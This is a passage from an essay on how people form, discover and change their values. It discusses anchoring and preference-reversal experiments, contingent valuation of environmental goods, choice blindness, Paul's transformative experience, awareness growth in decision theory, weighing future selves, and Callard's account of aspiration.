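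In a later experiment with a large sample, a random price had no effect on how much money people wanted for a bottle of wine. Ariely and colleagues had found a strong effect with wine, so familiarity with wine prices can't fully explain the later result, though it may have made participants rely less on the random price.

*The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that anchors reliably affect estimates of facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but that studies of what people would pay have had inconsistent results. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis by Maniadis and others of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, found a moderate correlation between the anchor and the price, smaller than in the early reports. The correlation was higher when the anchor was not random, which suggests that some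 participants treat an anchor as information.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers anchoring more broadly and finds a large effect overall, even after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. It also finds that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have a financial incentive to answer well. Another meta-analysis, *Anchoring in economics*, found instead that incentives made no discernible difference.

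The keyboard result therefore probably exaggerates how far a random number can move a price. Weaker anchoring suggests that people's price ranges are narrower than the first experiments implied, or that people settle on a price in some other way. It doesn't show that they had the price in memory, since a shopper who ignores her social security number and thinks of what a friend paid is still constructing her answer.

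### Whether practice reveals a preference or forms one

In 1996 Plott, who had once tried to make preference reversals disappear, proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*. He accepted that people often choose impulsively and inconsistently in an unfamiliar setting. But he thought that with practice, feedback and a reason to take care, they discover stable preferences they already had, and their choices come to reflect them.

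Some evidence supports him. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. If the gamblers in Las Vegas had played all week under these conditions, most would probably have stopped choosing one bet while putting a higher price on the other.

But people can become consistent without discovering anything. The woman who loses 7 chips each time she trades can stop the losses by changing either her prices or her choice. To tell whether people discover their preferences or construct them, researchers would have to give similar people different starting points and see whether practice leads them to the same preference.

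The auction for noise ran for only nine rounds. Groups of six to eight students wrote down bids, and the three lowest bidders heard the noise and each received the fourth-lowest bid as payment. Bids moved closer together within groups, but not between groups with different anchors. The average payment was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. A student who saw her neighbours' bids approach her own could easily have thought that they were all discovering the proper price.

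Plott's defenders can answer that nine rounds are too few and that, unlike the markets that eliminated preference reversals, this auction did not penalize inconsistency. That is reasonable, but it makes his hypothesis hard to refute unless they say in advance how much practice is enough.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between the two sides. They think people construct preferences in a new field and then keep them as they gain experience. In their example, an expectant father who has never thought about prams might favour a heavy one because it seems stable or a light one because it is easy to manoeuvre, and he doesn't know how much weight should matter to him. A mother who has owned a heavy pram knows that she wants a light one.

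In one study, 84 students with no experience of choosing between annoying noises read descriptions of them, listened to them, or chose between them. Some choices were easy because one noise was as loud and as long as the other but earned more points. Others involved trade-offs. The students who faced trade-offs developed stable preferences fastest.

The mother with the pram may really have discovered something, perhaps that her back hurt or that she couldn't get the pram up the steps, and she would have found this out whichever pram she had tried first. People can learn what they value in noises and prams through practice because they can feel the result. A surgeon who takes a beating heart from a donor for the tenth time gets better at the operation, but he can't learn from the operation whether he should do it.

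### What a lake is worth

Economists and psychologists have argued about constructed values most fiercely over the environment. Clean lakes and rare birds have no market price, so since the 1960s economists have asked people how much they would pay for them in an imaginary market. This method, *contingent valuation*, gained legal importance in 1989, when a US federal court gave stated preferences the same status as evidence from people's behaviour in assessing the damage polluters cause.

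When people are asked what they would pay for something, their answers often depend little on how much of it they would get. Residents of Toronto said they would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in a small part of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes a similar study of car safety. People offered only about 20% more for a device that would prevent 12 injuries per 100,000 than for one that would prevent 4.

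Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, who carried out the Ontario study, concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Baron doubts this because people are just as insensitive to quantity when they buy safety for themselves. He thinks many people base their answers on how important the type of good is and neglect the amount.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, offer another explanation, that people care strongly about such things but have never thought of their value in terms of money. As evidence, they cite a study in which people used multipliers to compare the seriousness of deaths from 34 causes with a standard loss to society. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had had a sum in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger.

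Instead, the two groups gave nearly the same multipliers. They rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 and 0.89 times the standard, which implies a cost of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. The correlation between the groups' ratings of the 34 causes was 0.94. People largely agreed on which deaths were worse for society, but the dollar values their answers implied depended almost entirely on the number they were given.

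Gregory and colleagues conclude that researchers who ask for such values should act like architects, who build something, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. They propose first finding out which aspects of a forest or river matter to people, such as wildlife, beauty or recreation. Respondents can then judge each aspect separately and decide how much weight to give it. Ruth did this on a small scale when she scored security systems for privacy and safety and had to choose a weight.

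If the value doesn't exist beforehand, researchers can't check whether respondents have built the right one. Gregory and colleagues therefore judge the method by its procedure, which should, for instance, cover the several ways people value nature and leave out anything legally irrelevant. They suspect that what people would pay to repair a damaged habitat depends strongly on whether nature or a company they detest caused the damage, but only the damage matters legally.

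This makes the answer more useful to a court but may move it further from what the respondent cares about. Someone who thinks a careless oil spill is worse than a natural one has not misunderstood the value of a beach. The researchers also decide which aspects to list and how to describe them, so they can't avoid influencing the values people form. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) extend the comparison with architecture and propose a "building code" to prevent the worst faults.

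Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values: A Constructivist Approach*, describes testing similar ideas on a river cleanup and a proposed energy tax. Citizens took part willingly and asked sensible questions about the analyses he gave them, but their answers still reflected only some of the factors that should have affected them.

Baron accepts that people construct many of their answers on the spot but denies that this shows they lack relevant values. A woman may value the lives of wild animals but not know what an oil spill does to sea otters, so she has to guess. With enough time and information, she might give an answer that followed from her values. This explanation is plausible for the otters but less so for the noise, since the students had just heard it and still let an irrelevant number affect their price.

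Some unfamiliar questions produce stable answers. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value states of health, found little evidence that reflection changed participants' preferences. It suggests that a minority of people may develop their preferences during questioning.

### Moral opinions reversed on the page

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg published a more direct test of moral attitudes in 2012. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate how far they agreed with a series of moral statements in a survey on a clipboard. Some participants rated statements about general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible, while others rated statements about issues then in the news, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail and Internet traffic to fight crime.

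The clipboard was rigged so that when the participant folded the first page over the back, a patch of glue removed a slip of paper and exposed different wording underneath. Two of her statements now had the opposite meaning, but her ratings stayed the same. The experimenter then asked her to read some of the statements aloud and explain her opinions.

Sixty-nine percent of the participants failed to notice at least one of the two reversals. Many went on to argue clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Hall and his colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

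Trust may explain part of the effect. People who see their own mark beside a statement have good evidence that they agreed with it, and may assume they misread it the first time. They may also see merit in both positions. Most people who think harming the innocent is wrong can imagine an exception, and being asked to explain their view gives them a reason to mention it.

Even so, the study makes it harder to rely on what people say about their own values. A fluent defence of an opinion is weak evidence that the person held it before, since these participants could fluently defend a view they had just rejected. Ariely and colleagues think people treat earlier choices as precedents for later ones. Participants in the Swedish study seem to have treated a choice they never made as a precedent.

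But the survey doesn't show that moral opinions in general are arbitrary. Nearly a third of the participants caught both changes, and none of the statements was about a situation that people had never considered. Agreeing with a reversed statement in an interview also doesn't show that someone would act on it the following week.

### From prices to moral values

A price is different from a moral value. A student who wants 60 cents to hear a noise has taken a stance on that exchange only, whereas Ines adopted a standard she could use to judge other cases, and applied her conclusion about the prison to the hospital.

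The noise experiments suggest that the effect may be narrow. After one of them, Ariely and colleagues asked participants to rank the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus and buying spoiled milk. The social security numbers that had changed participants' prices did not affect the ranking. In the experiment with three noises, students could choose between hearing a noise and having a finger squeezed in a vise. Of those who had started with the low anchor, 72% chose the noise, compared with 64% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 44 students the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 or 30 percentage points.

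The ratings of deaths show a similar contrast on a serious moral question. People were consistent about which deaths were worse but had almost no fixed idea of what a death was worth in dollars. Their dollar figures are therefore not evidence that they had no view about death.

Some people also refuse to put a price on what they value. Gregory and colleagues cite a study in which 35% of respondents refused to name a sum for cleaner air or offered nothing, although they rated it highly on other scales. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that surveys with direct questions and neutral wording are badly suited to ethical views about nature. When people with such views do give a number, it may depend more on the question than on their values.

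However, many moral problems are about how much of one good to give up for another, and the evidence from prices is more relevant to these. Slovic describes a choice between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in so that the two were equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

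Everyone involved presumably already valued both lives and money, so nobody had to learn a new value to answer, but the weight they gave each one changed with the question. New situations often require people to weigh things they have never had to trade against each other. The town that banned vehicles from its park had to decide how much quiet to give up for a child's electric car, and a survey might have produced an answer for or against allowing it.

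These experiments are less informative about values that people form over years. Participants in the main study of the noise spent about 25 minutes in the laboratory, and nobody asked them to defend their prices or told them what the other groups had said. Doctors argued about patients on ventilators for more than a decade before the Harvard committee reported. Their first reactions may have depended on accidents as trivial as an anchor, but they then had to give reasons to colleagues who had reacted differently. An arbitrary first answer is less likely to last through years of such argument than through nine rounds of listening to a noise. But countries still disagree about brain death, which suggests that argument doesn't always produce a single result.

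Patients often have to decide much faster. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about informed consent, in which a doctor explains the possible treatments and leaves the decision to the patient, and which is meant to respect what the patient already wants. But a patient who has never thought about a treatment may form a preference while the doctor is describing it, and the doctor has to choose how to describe it. MacLean concludes that doctors should accept that they are helping to construct the preference, and should help deliberately but without dominating the patient.

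## Choosing when the outcomes cannot yet be valued

A doctor may describe a treatment with perfect neutrality and still be unable to tell the patient what living with the result will be like, which is what he most wants to know. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines a man, blind from birth, who gets around well and is considering an operation that would let him see. He could watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would probably find his way around less well than before, because he has built his skills over a lifetime without sight. The doctor can explain all this, and could even tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but the man still won't know what it is like to see green.

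Decision theorists usually advise people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value of an option = the sum of (probability × value) over all its possible outcomes

For example, a bet on a coin toss that wins £10 or loses £6 has an expected value of 0.5 × £10 + 0.5 × (−£6) = £2. To use this rule, the blind man needs a list of possible outcomes, with a probability and a value for each. He can put "I can see" on his list, but he may have no idea how good it would be. In other new situations, people can't list every possible outcome.

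### Dracula's offer

*Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) begins with Dracula offering to make you a vampire. You have a few moments to decide, and you will never get another chance. You have talked to many vampires, and they all love their new lives. One of them, an old friend, is sure you will be happy too, but he says you have to become a vampire to understand why.

Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if people learn something from it that they could not have learned in any other way, usually what the experience is like. She calls it *personally transformative* if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. Tasting Vegemite for the first time normally transforms people only epistemically. Becoming a vampire would transform them in both ways, and Paul thinks having a first child does the same to most people.

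Paul (2015), in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting*, argues as follows:

1. People who are deciding whether to have a child usually compare what their lives would be like with a child and without one.
2. To make this comparison rationally, they need at least a rough value for each life.
3. The value of life as a parent depends largely on what it is like to be one.
4. Nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one.
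5. People without children therefore can't assign even a rough value to being a parent, so they can't rationally decide in this way either to have a child or to remain childless.

Prospective parents know some things about parenthood, such as roughly what it costs. But Paul thinks the experience itself may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything they knew.

Some decision rules work without probabilities, but they don't help here because they still require a person to know how good or bad the outcomes would be. A cautious diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can compare the worst version of each dish and order the steak instead of the seafood, but only because he has eaten good and bad seafood before. Someone who has never had Vegemite, or anything like it, can list "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as a possible outcome, but Paul thinks she can't tell how bad that would be.

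### How much people can know beforehand

Most critics attack the fourth premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Elizabeth Harman's argument that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Similarly, someone who has eaten red and green grapes can make a reasonable guess about how a yellow one tastes. Paul replies that if Harman learned what parenthood is like from such experiences, having a child would not have been transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition of a transformative experience, but it means her argument may apply to far fewer prospective parents than it seemed to.

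In *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, Friedman (2015) questions whether people need to know exactly what an experience is like to choose rationally. Someone who has never been in the jaws of a shark can still rationally prefer to stay out of them, and nobody takes seriously the possibility that this person would find the experience ecstatic. Friedman sees no reason to take similar doubts about parenthood more seriously when someone has spent years around parents and children.

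The shark case is easy because almost any plausible value for the experience leads to the same choice. With parenthood, some plausible values favor having a child and others favor not having one, so a prospective parent may need to know the value more exactly than a swimmer does. But this difference is in how close the decision is, and people also face close decisions about familiar things.

In a meta-analysis, Mathony and Messerli found that people were no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones (cited in Villiger, *Transformative Experience*, 2024). If that is right, Paul can't easily say that imagination is good enough for ordinary choices but useless for transformative ones.

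Friedman also denies that decision theory causes the problem. The theory requires people to act on their probabilities and values, but not to form those values by imagining each outcome. A woman who has always badly wanted a child can act on that wish. If she had no view, she could still add parenthood to her ranking, by Szpilrajn's theorem, but Paul is asking for a reason to put it in one place rather than another.

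### Assigning probabilities to one's own reaction

Richard Pettigrew and several other philosophers answer that people can treat their own future reaction as another uncertainty. A woman who doesn't know whether it will rain can give each possibility a probability. If she doesn't know how much she would value being a parent, she can also give a probability to each value it might have for her.

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, gives an example with three possible values. Suppose 10% of parents say that parenthood is the best thing in their lives, which we can score as 10. Another 60% say that it is good but not the best, which we can score as 3. The remaining 30% regret it, at a score of −12. A woman who thinks she is as likely as anyone else to end up in each group can calculate

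0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

If she scores her life without a child at 0, she should remain childless, even though 70% of parents are glad they had children. But a small change in the percentages would reverse this result. If only 24% regretted it and 66% were in the middle group, the total would be 1 + 1.98 − 2.88 = 0.1, and she should have a child.

A person can choose sensibly whether to become a parent without knowing what parenthood is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa in which everyone who looks into a mysterious box enjoys it, but nobody can say what they saw. Looking would still be sensible. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) adds that a new experience usually resembles some familiar ones, and that people often know enough from these resemblances to estimate how much they would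 like it.

Paul accepts that people can calculate in this way, but thinks they would be giving up something important. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes from her 2014 book, she says that people who ignore their own perspective would face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She wants them to choose *authentically*, meaning from their own point of view and for their own reasons. Her example is Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy. Paul finds it bizarre that Sally decides against having one only because she reads that parents report no greater emotional well-being than people without children.

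Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that people who consult a survey are trying to find out about themselves. Suppose a man reads that 70% of parents value parenthood highly and concludes that he has a 70% chance of doing so too. If he learned that these parents disagreed with him about everything else, he would stop relying on the survey, whereas someone who merely deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop. This seems right, and it makes Sally look less strange. Her lifelong wish for a child is evidence about how she would react, so she should look for parents who wanted a child as much as she does.

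She may have trouble finding them. Paul points out that researchers have barely begun to study which psychological traits predict who will be happy as a parent. Sarah Moss makes a related objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childbirth. Suppose half of all mothers call giving birth miraculous, but only 10% of those who give birth without an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know which figure applies to her. Similarly, a prospective parent may differ from the people surveyed in a way nobody has thought to measure. This is a reason to be less sure of the −0.8, but people often choose a career or a medical treatment on evidence that is no better.

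### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's solution is to choose for the sake of *revelation*, the discovery of what the new life is like and who one becomes in it. People who can't know whether they would enjoy being a parent can still know whether they want to find out. Those who don't want to can keep their present lives without claiming to know that they would be unhappy as parents. Paul thinks this also shows why it is wrong to tell childless people that they don't recognise what is best for them, since they may prefer to remain who they are even if they would be happier with children.

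Villiger reports three common objections. If the unknown experience of parenthood can outweigh its known drawbacks, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery as well. It is also unclear what sort of value discovery has. If its value lies in what the discovery feels like, nobody can know it beforehand, and if it doesn't, it should be one of the ordinary considerations that Paul says may be outweighed. Finally, someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and entering a convent, will discover what a new life is like either way.

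Discovery is a good reason to try Vegemite, since the worst outcome is an unpleasant taste, but it is a poor reason to have a child if it is the only one. *Choosing to be changed* objects that someone who decides only for the sake of revelation overlooks moral reasons and her existing sense of who she is. Paul agrees that moral values should influence these choices, but thinks they often permit more than one option. That is plausible, and discovery may then be one of several reasons that help someone decide.

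### Possibilities missing from the list

The prospective parents Paul describes can at least name the outcome they are unable to value, but before 1954 few doctors could have named the condition of Schwab's patient, whose heart kept beating after his brain had stopped working. When someone recognises a possibility she had never considered, decision theorists call this *awareness growth*.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, distinguish two forms of awareness growth. In *expansion*, people discover a new possibility for a factor they already consider, as when new parents discover a kind of tiredness in which they can still function reasonably well. In *refinement*, people learn that a factor they had never considered matters, as when parents learn that their child's sociability affects how much they themselves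 enjoy spending time with other people.

Suppose a doctor in the early 1950s is deciding whether to put an injured patient on a ventilator. She lists two outcomes, recovery with a probability of 0.6 and death with a probability of 0.4. She values recovery at 100 and death at 0, so the ventilator has an expected value of 60. The only other treatment has an expected value of 50, so she chooses the ventilator. Then she hears about Schwab's patient and realises there is a third possible outcome. She has to change her probabilities, because 0.6 and 0.4 already add up to 1.

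In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a condition for such changes and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. When people become aware of new possibilities, the probabilities of the old ones should keep the same ratio to one another. The doctor thought recovery was one and a half times as likely as death, and she should still think so. If she gives the third outcome a probability of 0.1, she should divide the remaining 0.9 into 0.54 for recovery and 0.36 for death. The name reflects that this is the opposite of usual Bayesian learning, in which people rule out a possibility and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If the doctor later ruled out the third outcome, she would divide both numbers by 0.9 and return to 0.6 and 0.4.

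The condition is attractive because hearing about a new possibility often gives people no reason to change their minds about the old ones. But the result depends on how they described the old ones. Before anyone had seen a patient like Schwab's, the doctor had no reason to prefer "the patient dies" to "the patient does not recover". If she had written "the patient does not recover", the third outcome would be one way of not recovering, so she would keep recovery at 0.6 and divide the other 0.4 into 0.3 for death and 0.1 for the third outcome.

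The condition also does not determine the probability of the third outcome, and it has no bearing on that outcome's value. If that value is v, the ventilator now has an expected value of 0.54 × 100 + 0.36 × 0 + 0.1 × v = 54 + 0.1v, which is more than 50 only if v is above −40. A doctor who considers such a patient dead may set v at 0 and go on using the ventilator. One who thinks that keeping the patient on the machine wrongs the patient and torments the family may set v at −60 and stop using it. The two doctors may agree on every probability and may both value recovery at 100 and death at 0, as they did before.

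### Valuing what one cannot describe

Steele and Stefánsson ask what people should do if they expect surprises but can't yet say what these will be. They suggest adding a *catch-all* to the list of possibilities, which stands for everything a person has not thought of. They also think Paul's cases are best understood this way. A woman deciding whether to have a child can't fully specify the experiences she might have, so her uncertainty goes beyond which one she will have.

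A person's choices may imply a value for the catch-all, which covers the circumstances they can't think of. Suppose a woman would rather have a child than remain childless under every circumstance she can think of, but still decides to remain childless. She is consistent only if she expects the circumstances she can't think of to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. But her choice doesn't show what value she should have given them.

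Steele and Stefánsson advise her to ask how she would judge the outcome if she were more aware but otherwise unchanged. If she knew the answer, she should adopt that judgment now. If she doesn't, she can weight each judgment she might reach by its probability:

value now = the sum of (probability of a future judgment × the value in that judgment)

For example, if she thinks there is a 70% chance she would rate the unknown outcome at −50 and a 30% chance she would rate it at 20, she should now value it at 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × 20 = −29. This simple version assumes that she is sure her awareness will grow, that nothing else about her will change, and that she doesn't mind which values she ends up with. It also assumes that she expects her probabilities for the listed events and the catch-all to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson concede that the principle behind it may rarely apply.

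The 70% and 30% need some basis. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest learning from earlier surprises, and propose something like Murphy's law, that the unexpected is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson think people can be more discriminating. Someone who has changed careers before may have found that some surprises were moderately good and others moderately bad. Karni and Vierø suggested in 2017 that people might instead have a general attitude towards meeting the unknown, which is close to Paul's idea of choosing for the sake of discovery. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as a last resort, because it reduces everything that might happen to the fact of being surprised.

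The method gives people a sensible way to plan for surprises, and it is hard to see what else a doctor in 1950 could have done. But it has her defer to her later self because that self is more aware, and awareness may not be enough to determine how she should value the outcome. Schwab, Mollaret and Goulon all knew what the third outcome looked like, yet Schwab judged it differently from the other two. If the doctor could have come to agree with either side without making a mistake, the 70% and 30% measure only how likely she is to adopt each view, not how likely she is to find the right answer.

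### Which self should decide

Steele and Stefánsson's simple version excludes changes of personality, but people often expect to change in ways other than becoming more aware. Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about choices that bring such changes in her 2006 paper "Big Decisions". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she held that these decisions affect the core of a person's beliefs and desires, can't be undone, and turn the person into someone different. The old self and the new one may then disagree about whether the decision was good.

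Pettigrew describes someone who values time with friends more than time with family, and who knows that adopting a child would reverse this. Suppose she now rates life without a child at 6 and life with one at 4. If she adopts, she will come to rate life with a child at 8. If she doesn't, she will go on rating life without one at 6. Pettigrew suggests giving each of her selves a weight and adding up their ratings. If her present self has a weight of w and her future self has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

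- adopting: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w
- not adopting: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

She should adopt if w is less than 1/2, so her decision depends on the weight. Pettigrew admits that his formula mainly lets us state this problem precisely.

He considers giving more weight to the selves that most resemble the present one. A left-wing voter who expects to become right-wing in old age could then ignore her future opinions when she votes. But the woman who values her friends could also dismiss her future self as a parent just because a parent would disagree with her, which seems narrow-minded. Asking which values she would *like* to have doesn't solve the problem, because that is likely to change too. She is glad now that she cares most about her friends, but as a parent she would be glad to put her family first.

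Giving the future self all the weight has worse results. Paul observes that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, but nobody considers this a good reason to have one. The enthusiasm of vampires is similarly weak evidence, since becoming a vampire may be what makes people approve of it. This is a stronger objection to relying on surveys than her worry about authenticity. Even if a woman could learn from a survey exactly how satisfied she would be as a parent, she would still have to decide how much her future self's satisfaction should count now.

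The sum also works only if we can measure both selves' satisfaction on one scale. If the future parent's 8 meant no more satisfaction than the present self's 5, adopting would come to 5 − w, which is below 6 whatever the weight. In a 2019 book, Pettigrew proposed a way to match the scales, treating the choice much like a decision by a group made up of a person's past, present and future selves. Paul objected in 2022 that people should not have to treat their own future selves as if they were other people.

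Some people do see their future selves as different people. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will change him. The socialist tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Chan raises a similar doubt about Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because believers may gain infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into someone else, he has no selfish reason to seek that happiness.

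Steele and Stefánsson would let people defer only to future selves who are more *enlightened*. This rules out the lobotomy, since the patient ends up understanding less. It may also rule out the rich Russian, if he has merely grown comfortable. The test is harder to apply for the woman who is thinking of adopting. As a parent, she would understand things about children that she doesn't now, but she might also forget what was good about her friendships. To decide which self is more enlightened, she would need to know how much each kind of understanding matters, and her two selves would probably disagree about that too.

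## Whether a new value is discovered or created

Suppose a woman adopts a child and comes to put her family before her friends. She may have discovered that family life was worth more than her friendships all along. Or perhaps neither was worth more, and she has only come to care more about her family.

People often confuse a change in what someone values with a change in what is valuable. *Not a Good Fix* (Klenk and van de Poel, 2023) illustrates the difference with the Junkers G.38, a 1930s airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury. Experts at the time considered it excellent. Experts today would call it bad because it was deafening and carried so few people, but they don't think their predecessors were mistaken. Klenk and van de Poel take this to suggest that the plane's value has changed, as well as people's opinion of it.

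A person's values can also change without any change in what is valuable. A man who grows up among slave owners and later turns against slavery has changed his values, but hardly anyone would say that slavery was acceptable before he changed them.

His case also shows that Ammann's test, whether the person could have taken another stance without making a mistake, works only if "mistake" means misapplying the values he already had. The man could have gone on approving of slavery without misapplying his values, as his neighbours did, so his values did change. If "mistake" also included being wrong about morality, and slavery really is wrong, then he would have made a mistake by continuing to approve of it. The test would then imply that his values never changed, which is plainly false.

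### Realists and constructivists on the drug

Ines knew all the facts about the drug that erases a night of agony, but her earlier judgments did not settle whether it was cruel. Philosophers disagree about whether she had anything left to discover.

*Realists* think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If using the drug is bad, it was bad before anyone invented it, and an inspector who approves of it is wrong even if all her judgments agree with one another. Ines changes her own values when she condemns the drug, but she doesn't make it bad. Realists need not share Dworkin's confidence that hard cases have right answers, but they have trouble explaining how Ines could find the right answer when there is one. If two inspectors listen to the prisoner all night, meet him at breakfast, and still disagree, a realist can say that one of them is wrong but may be unable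 to tell which.

*Constructivists* think that what is valuable depends on what follows from the standpoint of someone who values things. Kantian constructivists look for values that every rational agent is committed to, so they may hold that Ines was committed to a verdict just by being rational. Humean constructivists, as Sharon Street called them, start from whatever particular people happen to value. Maclure's *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value* defends a Humean version that emphasises evolution and shared history, and adds a requirement of coherence. But Ines can be coherent whichever verdict she adopts. For a Humean who goes only by her standpoint, she had nothing to discover, and she makes the drug bad by condemning it, at least from that standpoint.

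Allan Gibbard's example of Caligula, a tyrant who wants above all to make others suffer and whose values are perfectly consistent, is a well-known objection to Humean views. Nothing in his standpoint counts against the drug. A Humean has to accept this or explain what Caligula has overlooked.

### Whether the standards for an airliner can change

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that things are good or bad as members of a kind. Anyone who knows what an umbrella is knows roughly what makes a good one, but someone can know what a pebble is without knowing what a good pebble would be. Thomson called kinds like umbrellas *goodness-fixing*, and held that their standards don't depend on what anyone wants. Her view is a form of *constitutivism*, which explains what is good by what things are. If "doctor" is a goodness-fixing kind, then the nature of a doctor determined how a good one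 would treat Schwab's patient even before anyone had built a ventilator.

Klenk and van de Poel argue that Thomson can't explain what happened to the G.38. People now expect a good airliner to do little damage to the environment, but this was not a standard for airliners in the 1930s. If the kind "airliner" fixes the standards for airliners, it must have fixed different ones then. But on Thomson's view, a kind with different standards is a different kind. She can therefore say that a new kind of thing has appeared, but not that the standards for airliners have changed.

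One reply is that the G.38 was good *for an airliner of the 1930s*, just as a frying pan may be a good toaster for a pan, so both generations of experts can be right. Klenk and van de Poel object that the decade would then help determine what counts as good, although "airliner of the 1930s" was not supposed to be a goodness-fixing kind. They add that the two generations would no longer disagree, because they would be talking about different things. Constitutivists could instead let the standards for a kind vary with human needs. Klenk and van de Poel allow this, but think the view would then lose its main attraction, which is that it makes goodness independent of what people want.

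Thomson's defenders could reply more simply that perhaps a good airliner always had to carry people without doing much harm, and people have since learned how much harm its exhaust does. The standard would then have stayed the same while people's knowledge of the facts changed, as with the man who opposes pain and learns that a deep-sea animal feels it. Klenk and van de Poel think it is unhelpful to say that a good airliner has whatever properties it needs to serve its function. A standard about harm is more definite and covers the exhaust fairly well, but it wouldn't be enough if people also came to care about forests for their own sake.

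The doctors are harder for Thomson to explain. She held that people who know a kind also know its standards, so two doctors who know what a doctor is shouldn't disagree about what a good one does. She allowed that people may be unable to spell out a standard they know, which would explain why Mollaret and Goulon hesitated. It is less clear how she could explain doctors who had thought about these patients for years and still reached opposite conclusions.

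### Learning to love classics

Whatever makes things valuable, people have to come to value them. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes two ways in which people deliberately change themselves. She was a vegetarian visiting her extended family in Hungary, whose cooking always included meat. She decided that refusing it made her a bad guest, so she set out to eat it and even enjoy it. Callard calls this *self-cultivation*, because she already valued hospitality and was only working out what it required.

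In her early twenties she also began a doctorate in classics. She could see something good in a classicist's life, but if asked what she hoped for, she would have said something vague about fulfilment. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Plato, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She gradually came to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the texts, and responsible for passing them on. Callard calls this *aspiration*, the work of acquiring a value that one grasps only dimly at first.

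It is hard to say what reason an aspirant acts on. *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas, 2019) sets out Callard's argument, which compares two students in a music class. One only wants a good grade. The other also wants to learn to love music, and may promise herself chocolate for listening to a symphony a little longer. She isn't listening just for the grade, because she would reject any way of getting it that didn't help her appreciate music. She isn't listening just for the music either, because someone who already loved it wouldn't need the chocolate. Simply adding the two reasons together would describe a music lover who has strangely enrolled in a music appreciation course. Callard concludes that the student acts on a single *proleptic* reason with "two faces", one that appeals to the person she is now and one that reflects the person she is trying to become.

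Whether a new value develops entirely from old ones depends partly on what reasons a person can have for acquiring it. Many philosophers think people have reason to do only what they could arrive at by reasoning well from their present desires. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has, so a person's reasons for doing it can't all come from her present desires.

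A sceptic will say that Callard must have appreciated classics a little before she applied, and that this appreciation guided her studies just as hospitality guided her diet. Callard answers that students go to college partly to find out what is worth wanting, unlike a good shopper, who knows what she wants before she enters the shop. Students also differ from small children, whose parents and teachers decide what they should learn to value, because students do the work themselves without being able to say exactly what it is for.

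Katsafanas agrees that people acquire values in this way but sees no need for a new kind of reason. He once detested running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he began to enjoy things he hadn't noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had good enough reasons to run at every stage, though they changed and multiplied. This seems a better explanation than a reason with two faces, but it doesn't refute Callard's main point. Katsafanas ended up with a value he didn't have when he started, and his early reasons would have applied just as well to rowing.

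### The first person to hold a value

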